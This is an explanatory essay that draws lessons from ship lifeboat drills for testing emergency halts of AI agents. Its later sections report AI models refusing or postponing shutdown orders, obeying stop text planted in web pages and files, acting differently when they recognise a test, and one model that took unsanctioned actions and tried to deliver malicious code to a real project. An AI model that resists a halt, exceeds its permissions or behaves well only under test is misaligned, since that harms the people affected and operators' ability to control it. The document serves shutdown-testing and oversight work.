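The shop should know what caused the fault before it restarts the version that failed. It can go back to last week's version once it knows that the fault began with the new version and that the old one passes the tests. Waiting for a full explanation before rolling back would delay customers for no benefit.

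A fix also needs a test based on the failure that prompted it. When OpenAI paused internal use of the model that had posted to GitHub, it turned the model's failures into new tests. It then replayed some of the tasks on which the model had misbehaved, with new monitoring in place. The monitoring caught considerably more bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged those it missed to be of low severity. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards over the following weeks. A single clean replay is weak evidence that a fix works, because a replayed model doesn't always misbehave in the same way.

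Even a well-tested fix should go to a few agents first. OpenAI applied the same idea to training in August 2026, when it kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered evidence about the model's behaviour from smaller runs. Fable's return is a less convincing example. The limited stage involved Mythos, which had different safeguards and carefully chosen users, so it can't have revealed much about how Fable's new classifier would perform in public use.

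How long should the limited stage last? Suppose the shop restarts 10 of its 200 agents and an employee checks every refund. At the old fault rate, those 10 would issue one wrong refund every two minutes, or 15 in half an hour, so a clean half-hour practically rules out that the fix did nothing. But if the fix removed only 95% of the fault, the expected number is 0.75, and the chance of seeing no wrong refunds at all is

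e^(−0.75) ≈ 47%

If the errors occur independently, the chance falls to about 5% after two clean hours. The trial costs little if the payment company holds each refund until the employee has checked it.

One named person, in the shop's case the operations director, should then approve the full restart. In Fable's case, Axios reports that various agency heads gradually gave their approval. That may suit a dispute between a company and a government, but if a shop needed several signatures, each person would probably rely on the others to have checked.

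After a drill, the stopping equipment has to be made ready again. In its requirements for fire drills, SOLAS requires crews to return equipment used in drills to full working order immediately and to repair any faults they find as soon as possible. The same reasoning applies to lifeboats, since one left hanging over the side is not ready for an emergency. After a halt drill, engineers have to reissue the credentials they revoked, turn the supervisor programs back on, and reset the stop flag. They should then stop one agent again to check that the switch still works.

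## Scheduling and running the drill

During an abandon-ship drill, the crew operates some equipment and only simulates using the rest. SOLAS and national guidance set out which equipment to operate, based partly on how hard it is to put back afterwards.

### From the alarm to the log entry

The Maritime and Coastguard Agency asks ships to announce a drill to everyone on board before it begins. The general alarm then sounds, and people go to their muster stations. Crew members clear the cabins, or simulate clearing them, and check that everyone is suitably dressed and wearing a lifejacket correctly. They also practise searching for passengers trapped in their cabins.

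The agency recommends holding a fire drill at the same time. The fire is imaginary and should be in a different place for each drill, but the crew starts real pumps and, where practicable, runs water through the hoses.

Another signal sends the crew to the boats. The person in charge of each boat has a list of its crew and checks that they know their duties. The crew lowers at least one lifeboat, runs its engine, works the cranes that launch the liferafts, and tests the emergency lighting. On a passenger ship, the crews of the other boats should be able to watch, and the next drill uses a different group of boats. Anyone who couldn't leave their normal work must be free to attend the next drill.

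Finally, an officer logs the date, the type of drill and the boats used. If the crew held only part of the drill, the officer must also record how much they did and why. Without that rule, the officer could easily log a muster as a full drill even if the crew lowered no boats.

The most realistic steps happen less often:

| Equipment | Ordinary practice | Full use |
|---|---|---|
| Lifeboat lowered on wires | Lower at least one at each drill | Each boat in the water every 3 months |
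| Free-fall lifeboat, which drops into the sea from a ramp | Board, strap in and go through the launch, stopping just before the release | Drop the boat with only its operating crew, or lower it empty |
| Evacuation slide | Go through the procedure up to the moment before deployment | Each slide at least every 6 years |
| Liferaft lowered by crane | Work the crane | Inflate and lower a raft every 4 months where practicable, if necessary one kept for training |

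A slide may go six years without being deployed, so IMO also requires its operators to take part in a full deployment every two years if practicable, and at least every three. They can do this with a similar slide on another ship or ashore.

### What realism has cost

In the 1990s, Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) became worried that lifeboats were hurting the people who practised with them. It searched ten years of its records, and its *Review of Lifeboat and Launching Systems' Accidents* (2001) lists 12 deaths and 87 injuries, all during training or testing. Falls overboard killed the same number of seafarers. Over roughly the same period, the MAIB had no report under British rules of a merchant ship using its lifeboats to evacuate people in an emergency.

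Hooks accounted for seven of the 12 deaths. SOLAS requires lifeboats on ships built since July 1986 to have hooks that can open while carrying the boat's weight, and some of these mechanisms are complicated. If the crew resets a hook wrongly when recovering the boat, it can open by itself at any time until the boat next goes into the water. A drill can therefore leave a boat more dangerous than before without anyone noticing.

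Someone was killed on the container ship Nicolai Maersk in Auckland while the crew was stowing a boat during a lifeboat drill. The winch motor kept cutting out, according to TAIC's *Container vessel "Nicolai Maersk", fatality during lifeboat drill, Auckland, 13 February 2001*, a report by New Zealand's transport accident investigators. Someone then operated the motor's electrical contactor by hand, which bypassed the switches that should have stopped the winch.

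More recent counts cover more countries. InterManager, an association of ship managers, collects accident records from around the world. *Lifeboat Incidents*, from the surveyors' institute IIMS, gives InterManager's total for 1981 to 2023 as about 420 deaths and 346 serious injuries. InterManager's secretary general, Szymanski, puts the deaths at about 540 in *Why lifeboat safety must be taken seriously*, but this may be a confusion with the number of incidents. In 2024, InterManager reported 538 incidents, including 50 near misses. Only 19% of them were in IMO's database, so official figures probably miss most accidents.

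The institute adds that over 98% of lifeboat incidents happen in drills, maintenance, inspections or training. Crews hardly ever launch lifeboats in an emergency, so this doesn't show that drills are more dangerous than emergencies. The risk at any one drill also seems small. Szymanski's figures suggest a fleet of about 35,000 cruise ships, container ships, bulk carriers and tankers. If each holds one drill a month and ten people die a year, that is about one death per 42,000 drills. The true rate could be several times higher or lower, since many accidents go unrecorded and the death count includes naval vessels, oil rigs and maintenance work.

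Even a small risk can put crews off practising, and Szymanski says many are reluctant to test the boats. The UK Chamber of Shipping, which counted 60 deaths in lifeboat testing over ten years, argued in 2017 that simulators could make training safer, MarineLink reports. But a simulator can't reveal that a particular ship's hook has worn out. *Lifeboat Incident Survey 2000* (2000), by the shipping industry bodies INTERTANKO, OCIMF and SIGTTO, says some design faults might never have come to light without regular exercises.

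IMO kept the requirement to launch the boats, but in 2004, to reduce injuries, it amended the rule that each boat's operating crew must be aboard during the launch. IMO's *MSC/Circ.1127* (2004) urged governments to apply the change before it took effect in 2006. IMO's *Clarification of SOLAS Regulation III/19* (2009) stated explicitly that the crew need not be aboard during launching, unless the master decides otherwise after considering safety. The crew must still handle the boat once it is in the water. The British guidance, however, calls for launching each boat with its crew aboard.

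An empty boat puts much less weight on the hooks than a full one, so SOLAS also requires a separate test, at least every five years, in which the release gear must work under 1.1 times the weight of the fully loaded boat. Bad weather is harder to cover. MAIB points out that masters sensibly hold drills in good conditions, so nobody knows the limits of the boats or their crews in bad weather.

The refund shop can divide its tests in a similar way. It can connect 220 copies of its agents, 10% more than it normally runs, to a simulated payment company and then halt them. Its staff can practise their duties on a few real agents.

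### Failures that practice had not covered

Halting refund agents for a drill is unlikely to injure anyone, but the halt can cause other damage. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, had an outage on 5 December 2025 that began when its staff used a killswitch.

Cloudflare's staff used their killswitch when there was no emergency to stop. They were rolling out protection against a newly discovered security flaw, and an internal testing tool couldn't handle the change, so they turned it off with a killswitch designed to disable misbehaving traffic rules quickly. According to Cloudflare (2025), staff had used the killswitch successfully in several earlier incidents and followed the written procedure this time, but they had never used it on a rule that ran another set of rules. The killswitch correctly skipped that rule, but later code looked for the rule's result,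 found nothing and crashed because of a bug that had been there for years. For about 25 minutes, the crash affected customers who accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic.

The Surfing Complexity blog post *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) describes the outage as being "burned by a system designed to improve reliability". Like a good emergency stop for agents, the killswitch was fast and only turned things off. The change reached the whole network within about a minute, which left no time to notice the error on a few servers first. An operator can reduce this risk by reserving the fast channel for emergencies and switching off anything less urgent gradually.

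The earlier successes also gave Cloudflare less assurance than they seemed to. If the refund shop halts idle agents every Monday, then after fifty clean halts it still knows almost nothing about whether it can halt an agent that is waiting for a bank's reply or has just started a sub-agent. The shop should list everything its agents do and test the stop during each activity.

Facebook (2021) admits that its large disaster drills, called storms, had never simulated the loss of its whole backbone, the network that joins its data centres. The company had prepared for disasters since Hurricane Sandy in 2012, according to Meta, its parent. On 4 October 2021, a command issued during routine maintenance cut the data centres off from one another. *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022) puts the outage at about six hours.

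The outage also affected the internal tools that engineers would use to fix it, and Facebook's separate emergency network failed, as TechTarget notes. Measures that keep intruders out slowed the engineers down, though Facebook considers better everyday security worth a slower recovery. The storm drills may still have helped with the restart, which caused no further system-wide failures.

Cloudflare had a similar weakness, because its staff reach their own systems through Cloudflare's security products. A network-wide outage could lock them out, and only a handful of people had an emergency way in. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* describes how the company built backup access for 18 important services, tried it in small teams, and held a drill with more than 200 people on 7 April 2026.

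The refund shop should likewise hold some of its drills without the company's usual login and chat systems. If the on-call engineer can reach the stop command only through one of those systems, it is better to find that out in a drill than in an emergency when that system has failed.

### How often to test

Suppose hidden faults in the stopping mechanism arise at random, at a rate of λ per day, and a test every T days finds and repairs them. When λT is small, the chance of a fault between two tests is about λT. A fault is equally likely to arise early or late in the interval, so on average it goes unnoticed for T/2 days. The share of the time when the mechanism is broken is therefore about

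λT × (T/2) ÷ T = λT/2

With one fault per 200 days, λ is 1/200. The approximation is too high for long intervals, where the exact formula, 1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) ÷ (λT), is better:

| Test interval | Approximate share of time broken | Exact share |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 1.75% | 1.7% |
| 30 days | 7.5% | 7.1% |
| 90 days | 22.5% | 19.5% |
| 365 days | 91% | 54% |

An operator that tests once a year, as many might to pass an audit, would have a broken emergency stop more than half the time.

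The fault rate of one per 200 days is an assumption, and a new operator won't know its own rate. It can start with weekly tests and count the faults. Three in a year would suggest about one per 120 days, although such a small count leaves a lot of uncertainty.

The formula also assumes that a test never breaks anything. If engineers forget to reset the stop after one test in 50, and nobody notices until the next test, that adds about 2 percentage points to the share of time the stop is broken, however often they test. With weekly testing, the share rises from 1.75% to 3.75%, so the tests cause more than half of it. This mistake is like the badly reset hook, and it is why engineers should stop one more agent after putting everything back.

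The best interval depends on what a test costs. Let *c* be the cost of one test and *D* the expected loss for each day that the mechanism is broken. The average daily cost is

c/T + (λT/2) × D

and it is lowest when

T = √(2c ÷ (λD))

If the refund shop has one real emergency a year and a broken stop would make it £15,000 worse, *D* is 15,000 ÷ 365, or about £41. If halting all the agents for half an hour costs £300, the best interval is about 54 days. An automatic check that costs £3 is worth running every five days or so. The best interval is proportional to the square root of the test's cost, so a test that costs a hundredth as much is worth running ten times as often.

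SOLAS requires ships' crews to test the general alarm and run the lifeboat engines every week, which takes little effort, but to launch boats and deploy slides much less often.

Cheap tests miss some faults, so they can't replace expensive ones. If the shop's weekly check finds 80% of faults and a full live halt every 90 days finds the rest, the stop is broken for about

0.8 × 1.75% + 0.2 × 22.5% = 5.9%

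of the time. Most of that comes from the fifth of faults that only the full halt can find. The shop would gain more by making the weekly check cover more kinds of fault than by running it every day.

### Forgetful crews and changing software

A ship's crew usually changes faster than its equipment, because crew members forget what they have learned and new people replace them. SOLAS requires instruction on all of the ship's life-saving and fire-fighting equipment within every two-month period, and new crew members must be trained on it within two weeks of joining.

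Repetition doesn't guarantee that people get a procedure right. MAIB found that many accidents happened with trained, experienced seafarers in charge who saw the equipment almost daily. It recommends teaching the reason for each step, because people who know the reason are more likely to remember the step under pressure. At the refund shop, that means listing the payments clerk's call to the payment company and explaining why it comes before anyone repairs the database.

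Software can change several times a day, though it doesn't forget procedures as a crew might. In 2026, Cloudflare deployed new versions of one of its systems more than 50 times in seven days. At that pace, a monthly drill would test about one version in 200. A successful drill on the first of the month may be weak evidence about the software running on the tenth.

It makes sense to test the software with each release and the staff on a regular schedule. Before a release reaches customers, an automatic test can start an agent, stop it halfway through a fake refund and check that no payment follows, with no need for staff to attend. The software also needs regularly scheduled tests, because some faults occur without a new release, for example when a certificate expires or a payment company changes its system without telling anyone.

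SOLAS already combines the calendar with triggers, such as the 25% rule for crews. A percentage works for people, because a team can usually manage if one member in ten is unprepared. It doesn't work for software, where one changed line can disable the stop. The refund shop could use these triggers:

| Change | Test | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| New model version, or a major change to the prompts | Halt a copy during every kind of action, then halt a few live agents | Before the version goes to all agents |
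| New tool | Stop an agent while it is using the tool, and check for a safe state | Before live use |
| New permissions or credentials | Revoke one and check that the receiving system refuses it | The same day |
| More agents than in the last full test | Recalculate the time limit and halt a copy at the new size | Before adding them |
| Change to the stop, or to the logins and networks it depends on | Every automatic test, then halt a few live agents | Before relying on it |
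| More than a quarter of any shift's response staff without a drill on the present system in the past month | Staff drill | Within 24 hours |

The shop should apply the last rule to each shift separately. If 12 people share the duties and only the three people on the Sunday night shift haven't drilled, the overall figure is exactly 25%, which doesn't trigger a drill. The live halts in this table would also be impractical for an operator that releases several times a day, but it can do them once a day, on whichever version is running.

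### Five stages of realism

An operator who has never halted its agents shouldn't begin by halting all of them. It can work up to that in stages, as Cloudflare did when it held small exercises before its 200-person drill:

| Stage | Start only if | Stop early if |
|---|---|---|
| *Discussion:* staff talk through an incident | Everyone has the current duty list and procedure | Two people claim the same duty, or nobody does; correct the list first |
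| *Isolated copy:* engineers halt copies of the agents | No credential in the copy works on a live system | Anything from the copy reaches a live system |
| *Small live share:* staff halt 10 of the 200 agents | The copy has stopped safely during every kind of action | An agent outside the ten stops, or staff can't repair an order |
| *Full live halt:* staff halt all 200 | Two small halts in a row have gone well, a second way to stop works, and people are ready to process refunds | Complaints build up faster than people can handle them, or another service fails |
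| *Unannounced drill:* staff have to notice a planted fault | The same staff have completed a full live halt | Someone is about to do something irreversible or alert customers |

The discussion takes an hour and will probably turn up a wrong telephone number or an absent deputy, but it can't show whether the stop works. Engineers can test that on the isolated copy, which they can break as often as they like. They should try difficult cases there, such as a lost connection halfway through the stop command or a supervisor program that restarts every agent.

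Even a careful copy differs from the live system. Halting ten live agents tests the real credentials and the real payment company while putting few customers at risk. But only the full halt can test whether the order database can handle all 200 agents restarting. They should restart gradually, even in a drill.

An expert quoted by TechTarget says most organisations dislike live failure tests and avoid them, partly because network teams worry about causing a real outage. Cloudflare's killswitch shows why that worry is reasonable. The worry justifies going through the earlier stages first, but it is a weak reason never to test the full halt, because the operator would then use the whole mechanism for the first time during a real emergency.

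It is too dangerous to halt some agents for practice, such as those that assign ambulances. For these agents, the operator can borrow the approach ships take with evacuation slides. Staff go through every step before the final command on the live system, then give that command on a separate system of the same kind. They can attempt a full halt of the live agent only once human dispatchers have taken over all the calls and shown that they can keep up.

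In the first four stages, staff know that something is about to happen, so those drills barely test detection. At the shop, noticing the wrong refunds took 32 of the 52 minutes. An unannounced drill can measure that delay, but ship drills can't serve as a model for it because crews know about them in advance. Facebook also publicised its storms widely. SiliconANGLE (2016) reports that even the people restocking the headquarters kitchens could read about them on signs on the walls. For one drill, the team forgot to tell the other offices, and the traffic problems surprised staff there.

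A surprise drill should surprise only the people whose response it tests. The operations director, a contact at the payment company, and anyone whose work would stop need advance notice. The planted fault, such as an unexplained refund to an account the shop owns, should look real but cost customers nothing. Two surprise drills a year are probably enough, because staff who expect them may start to treat real alerts as drills.

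Every live stage needs a controller who has no other duty and can call off the drill. If customers are waiting too long, the controller should call it off and restart the agents in small groups. If some agents ignore the stop, or a real fault turns up, restarting the agents would be the worst response, so the controller says "real emergency", the stopped agents stay stopped, and the duty list applies as usual.

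### A sample drill

This is a plan for the refund shop's first full live halt. All the staff know the date, and the controller works in the accounts department.

**Operation:** halt all 200 refund agents, without rolling back the model.

The drill can start once the last two small halts have gone well, the backup stop has worked that week, four people are ready to process refunds by hand, and the warehouse and the payment company know about the drill.

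**Call it off if:** more than 40 customers are waiting, any service other than refunds fails, or a real fault appears.

| Step | Who |
|---|---|
| At 10:05, send an unexplained £1 refund to the shop's own account | Controller |
| Report the refund and pause all the agents | Shift leader |
| Ask the payment company to hold all refunds | Payments clerk |
| Read the controller's card saying that the fault is confirmed, and order a shutdown | Duty manager |
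| Block new agents, send the stop command and go through the register | On-call engineer |
| Watch the payment company's log for ten minutes after the last agent is marked as stopped | On-call engineer |
| Find the half-finished orders, and complete or reverse each one | Payments clerk and second engineer |
| Process new complaints by hand | The four stand-ins |
| Approve the restart | Operations director |
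| Restart 10 agents, check their refunds, then restart the rest in groups of 40 or fewer | On-call engineer |
| Tell the payment company to release the genuine refunds | Payments clerk |
| Reset the stop, reissue the credentials, and stop one more agent to check | On-call engineer |
| Write down the time of every step, and afterwards any that people skipped or simulated, with the reason | Customer service clerk |

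## Testing agents that may resist or recognise the test

The sample drill assumes that an agent which keeps running does so because of an ordinary fault, such as a lost connection. Ship drills can make a similar assumption, since passengers may panic or go back for their luggage and a winch may jam, but the ship doesn't work against its own evacuation. An AI agent might resist a halt because it has a task to finish and can treat an order to stop as an obstacle. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier experiments had already found some resistance to shutdown in advanced models.

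### Asking an agent to stop, and making it stop

A *compliance* test sends the agent a readable order to stop and checks whether it obeys. An *enforcement* test checks whether the operator can stop the agent even if it disobeys, for example by revoking its credentials or ending its process. Passing one test is weak evidence of passing the other, because agents might obey every order in a company whose kill command broke months ago, or ignore every order and still stop when an engineer ends their processes.

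If the refund shop's engineer sends a stop message and revokes the credentials in the same second, nobody will learn how many of the 200 agents would have stopped when asked. There is no reason to delay the revocation in a real emergency, but in a drill the engineer can send the message, wait 30 seconds, record which agents have stopped, and then cut off the rest.

Enforcement matters more, because even very obedient agents are not obedient enough in large numbers. If each agent obeys 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all 200 stop is

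0.999^200 ≈ 82%

At 99% it is only 13%. Compliance is still worth testing. An agent that cooperates can finish the transfer it has started, leaving staff less to repair, and the shop may not want to use a new model version at all if it often ignores orders.

### How ShutdownMod tests compliance

Biyani and colleagues' method, published in October 2026, turns a recording of an agent's work into a compliance test. It cuts the recording short, inserts an order to stop, and asks a model to continue from there as if it had done the work so far. The model can end the task, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or ask for a check of the order's digital signature. The instructions identify the trusted operator's key in advance, so a model that doubts the order can have it verified. A controller program reads the reply and blocks any further work on the task.

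The researchers took 50 recordings from each of three collections. SWE-bench Verified consists of bugs to fix in real software, Terminal-Bench 2 of jobs to do by typing commands, and SWE-chat of sessions in which developers worked with a coding agent. With seven models, six orders and ten cutting points per recording, that made 63,000 planned tests. The percentages below are the replies in which a model refused, postponed or carried on working:

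| Order | What it tells the agent | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct stop | Stop now | 0.6% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| Managerial intervention | A human overseer wants an emergency halt | 0.6% | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| Production incident | Another system is down and needs the resources | 0.7% | 6.1% | 2.4% |
| Scheduled shutdown | The scheduler has issued a shutdown signal | 1.0% | 6.4% | 1.2% |
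| Task cancellation | The team no longer wants the work | 0.5% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| Token-budget warning | The agent has used 95% of its allowance and must stop | 1.5% | 4.4% | 1.2% |
| All six | | 0.8% | 3.6% | 1.4% |

Telling an agent that nobody wants its work any more produced the least resistance in all three collections, but no order was the worst everywhere. The differences between models were larger:

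| Model | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat | No stop registered, Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% | 26.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% | 28.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% | 5.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% | 1.2% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.03% | 0.3% | 0% | 0.3% |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 6.1% |

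Qwen looked nearly as obedient as the other models when fixing bugs, but much less obedient when typing commands, so a good result on one kind of work does not reliably predict a good result on another. None of these tests involved refunds.

The last column matters most to someone running a drill. The headline rates leave out replies in which the model neither stopped nor kept working, for example because it got the format of its answer wrong. Some of those models were probably trying to stop, but if the operator's system acts only on a correctly written reply, the agent is still running. On Terminal-Bench, Fable 5 never refused or kept working, but about one reply in 16 did not register as a stop.

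ShutdownMod records what a model decides in its next reply or two, so it can't show that a process has permanently ended. It also gives a perfect score to an agent that persuades its operator never to send the shutdown order.

### Disobedience or reasonable doubt

An agent that keeps working after an order to stop may have a good reason. Its operator told it to finish the job, and a sensible agent is wary of new instructions that arrive partway through, because a genuine order can look identical to a fake one from a stranger.

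The agents' stated reasons partly support this view. In 39% of the non-compliant replies on Terminal-Bench, the agent called the order suspicious, though most of these replies came from Qwen, and in few of them had the agent used the signature check. Other replies look like misunderstandings. Kimi read a budget warning as a deadline and wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget." On SWE-chat, Qwen failed to comply with 18% of direct stops. But in nearly half of all the non-compliant replies to that order, almost all of them Qwen's, the agent accepted the order and then chose the option to postpone, seemingly by mistake.

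The researchers also ran the benchmark tests without a signature to check. Qwen's non-compliance on Terminal-Bench was then 47.5%, compared with 11.7% in the main runs, and Fable 5's was 23%, compared with zero. These comparisons overstate the benefit of signatures, because the runs without them also counted replies that registered no decision as non-compliance. If every reply without a registered stop counts as non-compliance in both sets of runs, the signature check is associated with a fall from 47.5% to 26.1% for Qwen, from 29.1% to 5.9% for Kimi and from 23% to 6.1% for Fable 5. DeepSeek's rate rose from 6.7% to 28.5%, perhaps because the extra procedure gave it more chances to make mistakes.

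Agents should be somewhat suspicious of stop orders. If the refund shop's agents stopped for anyone, a customer could shut down refunds by writing a stop order in a complaint. When the researchers hid stop orders in files and query results that the agents read during their work, Gemini obeyed 26 of 32, Grok obeyed 15, Fable 5 obeyed one and Qwen obeyed none.

Doubt can't explain all the non-compliance, though. On SWE-chat, 61% of the non-compliant replies came after the controller had confirmed the signature, although these probably include many of the wrong-button cases. Kimi, for instance, verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because it had finished a fix but not submitted it. In 12% to 26% of non-compliant replies, depending on the collection, the model openly put the task ahead of the order. Such replies make up less than 1% of the total, but half of the non-compliant replies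 on SWE-bench gave no reason, and a model's stated reason may not be the real one.

Drill judges should fail an agent that keeps paying refunds because it doubts the halt order, since the money still goes out. The fix depends on why the agent kept going. Signed orders and simpler commands can help a doubtful or confused agent, but one that prefers its task to a verified order needs a stop that doesn't depend on its agreement.

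### Stopping somebody else's agent

When a harmful agent visits a website, the site's owner controls only what the agent reads and can't revoke its credentials or end its process. In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2026) present KILLBENCH, a benchmark that measures whether text on a web page can halt such an agent before it finishes. They gave web-browsing agents 550 harmful requests, such as collecting people's personal details. They put a stop text on the second page each agent visited, so any agent that had not already refused the request read the text.

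Some models refuse most harmful requests on their own, so the researchers' main measure covers only runs in which the agent reached the halting text. On average, AutoGuard, a passage chosen by an automated search, halted 47% of these runs immediately. A handwritten command halted 46%, a legal warning 23%, and a computer-optimised string of characters 4%. AutoGuard reached 98% in its best combination of model and set-up, but its average fell to 16% when the agent's own instructions were to ignore such texts. These figures are upper limits for real websites, where an agent may never open the right page, and each comes from running the experiment once.

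The texts also stopped agents that were doing nothing wrong. With GPT-5.2, the only model in this comparison, the results were:

| Text on the page | Harmful runs halted at once | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.7% |
| Handwritten command | 52.9% | 0.8% |
| AutoGuard | 50.0% | 22.0% |
| Legal warning | 31.9% | 1.6% |
| Optimised string | 6.1% | 48.4% |

A website owner has to persuade an agent to stop when its operator wants it to carry on, and the operator can rewrite the agent's instructions to resist persuasion. The refund shop halts its own agents, so it has no opposing operator. KILLBENCH rewards an agent for obeying a stop order on a page it reads, while ShutdownMod treats obeying an order planted in a file as an error. The shop should want agents that do badly on KILLBENCH, as long as it can stop them by its own means.

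### When the agent recognises the test

Crews presumably behave differently in announced drills too, since they are awake and dressed and nobody is frightened. But an announced drill shows that they can lower the boat, and on a sinking ship they would have every reason to do it again. Hardly anyone doubts that an agent can stop. A compliance test is meant to show whether it will, but an agent that stops only when it suspects a test gets the same score as one that always stops.

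Suppose the shop sends 300 stop orders in tests and its agents obey all of them. If the tests are independent, the shop can be about 95% confident that the true rate of disobedience is below 3 ÷ 300, or 1%. But suppose the agents recognised 90% of the tests and always obey when they recognise one. Only 30 tests are informative, and the limit rises to 3 ÷ 30, or 10%. In practice, nobody knows what share of the tests the agents recognised.

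The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, met this problem when it studied an incident in its own testing. In July 2026 it was measuring the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5, which had open internet access and some safety filters turned off. In nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case it tried to get malicious code into a real software project, while describing the people it was targeting as part of the exercise. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

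In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, published in October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed that case. They returned to the moment before the attack, edited the model's summary of its own progress, and let it continue with simulated tools. They inserted as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With about four, Mythos 5 more often than not said, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. When it simply resumed its task, it attacked in every run they observed, even with all 16. Adding a section that told it not to attack prevented the attack in most runs, but it still attacked in three of 25. An operator therefore shouldn't rely on an agent's assurance that it would obey a stop order instead of sending one to test it.

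The institute then ran eight models through 100 invented hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5 in none. Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that the exercise might be a test of its conduct, and Anthropic's newer models considered this far more often. Järviniemi and colleagues can't say how much of the drop comes from better behaviour and how much from recognising the test. The institute and Anthropic disagree about the explanation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

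Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, but in 89% it stated that its tool results were fabricated. It might have been more careful if it had thought the targets were real. Similarly, an agent in an isolated copy of the refund shop could ignore a stop order because it has worked out that no money is moving.

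The institute still recommends treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, even when the model says it is in one. Mythos 5 had made a similar claim when dealing with real people, and was wrong. The same rule suits halt drills. An agent that ignores the order has failed, whatever it believed about the exercise. A clean pass should carry less weight than a failure, and less still if the agent had no practical way to continue. When Mythos 5 held back from an attack, it mostly cited practical obstacles, which might not be there next time.

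### Tests that are harder to recognise

Building tests from real work seems to make them harder to recognise. Biyani and colleagues had two other models estimate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. Tests built from SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench scored 0.95 and 0.98 on average, while those built from real developer sessions in SWE-chat scored 0.79. Transcripts of genuine use in a separate collection scored 0.81, so the SWE-chat tests looked about as natural as real work. Without the shutdown exchange, however, the same SWE-chat sessions scored only 0.43, which suggests that the shutdown order itself is much of what makes them look like tests. The agent under test may also notice things that the two judging models did not.

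The refund shop can replay its own old complaints in the same way. It can also make stop orders routine by sending the same signed message whenever it halts agents, including for updates and at the end of the day. The agent then cannot infer from a drill's stop order that anything unusual is happening.

A live drill is harder for agents to recognise than a laboratory test, because the customers, the payments and the order to halt are all real. Agents that can read the company's email or calendar could still learn of the drill from a notice to staff, so the plan is best kept where they can't read it.

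Surprise timing mainly tests whether staff notice trouble, but with agents it is useful for testing halts at different points in their work. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen's non-compliance was 22% in the first tenth of the recordings and 3% in the last. On SWE-bench, DeepSeek's rose from 1.6% to 6.1% over the same span, so a drill that always halts agents at the start of a job could miss most of DeepSeek's non-compliance. Random timing doesn't stop an agent from recognising a drill by the wording of the order, and an agent that keeps memories between jobs may learn to recognise drills.

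An enforced stop avoids most of these difficulties, since it should work whether or not the agent recognises the drill. The shop can test it with a stand-in, a simple program that has an agent's credentials and network access, ignores every message, and keeps trying to send £1 to the shop's own account. The stand-in needs no AI model, so it can't recognise the test. If the engineer can't stop it, the shop shouldn't rely on its agents to stop when asked.

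The stand-in only keeps going, but a capable agent might look for another route or interfere with the stop itself. To test for that, the shop can give skilled security testers an agent's permissions on an isolated copy and ask them to keep working after the halt. If they manage it, an agent might too. If they fail, that is decent evidence that agents no better at hacking would also fail, though the shop will need to repeat the exercise when it installs a more capable model.

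## Timing the drill and reading the result

In the refund shop's sample drill, a clerk writes down the time of every step. The result can vary widely depending on which two of those times you subtract.

### Nine answers from one drill

Suppose the drill went like this:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:05 | The controller's £1 refund appears in the payment log |
| 10:11 | The shift leader notices it |
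| 10:13 | The shift leader orders a pause |
| 10:14 | The control screen shows the command as sent |
| 10:16 | The last agent pauses |
| 10:19 | The last queued refund reaches the payment company |
| 10:41 | Staff repair the last half-finished order |

With three possible starts and three possible ends, the same drill gives nine times:

| Clock starts at | Command sent | Last agent paused | Last outside effect |
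|---|---|---|---|
| First sign (10:05) | 9 minutes | 11 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Alert (10:11) | 3 minutes | 5 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Order (10:13) | 1 minute | 3 minutes | 6 minutes |

The halt time is 14 minutes, because the fault was detectable from 10:05 and refunds were still going out at 10:19. A manager could also truthfully report a halt in one minute. Reaching a safe state took 36 minutes, which the shop should report separately.

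The stop time of 10:19 is confirmed only after the engineer has watched the payment log for ten minutes and seen nothing more. If a forgotten timer sends another refund at 10:24, the halt time becomes 19 minutes and the engineer starts the ten-minute watch again.

The clerk should also record the time for each stage separately. In this drill, detection took 6 minutes, decision 2, spread 3 and completion 3. Staff knew the date of the drill, so the 6 minutes are a poor guide to how long detection would normally take. Replacing them with the 32 minutes that detection took on the morning of the real fault gives a total of 40 minutes, a more realistic estimate for an ordinary day. Nobody could calculate that estimate from the drill's total time alone.

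### What SAFEGUARD measured at sea

Some of the best timings of ship passengers come from SAFEGUARD, an EU-funded project that ran from 2009 to 2012. It held five assembly drills on three ships, according to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*, published on the EU's research website:

| Ship | Type | Passengers aboard |
|---|---|---|
| SuperSpeed 1 | Ferry without cabins | 1,431 and 1,349 |
| Jewel of the Seas | Cruise ship | 2,292 |
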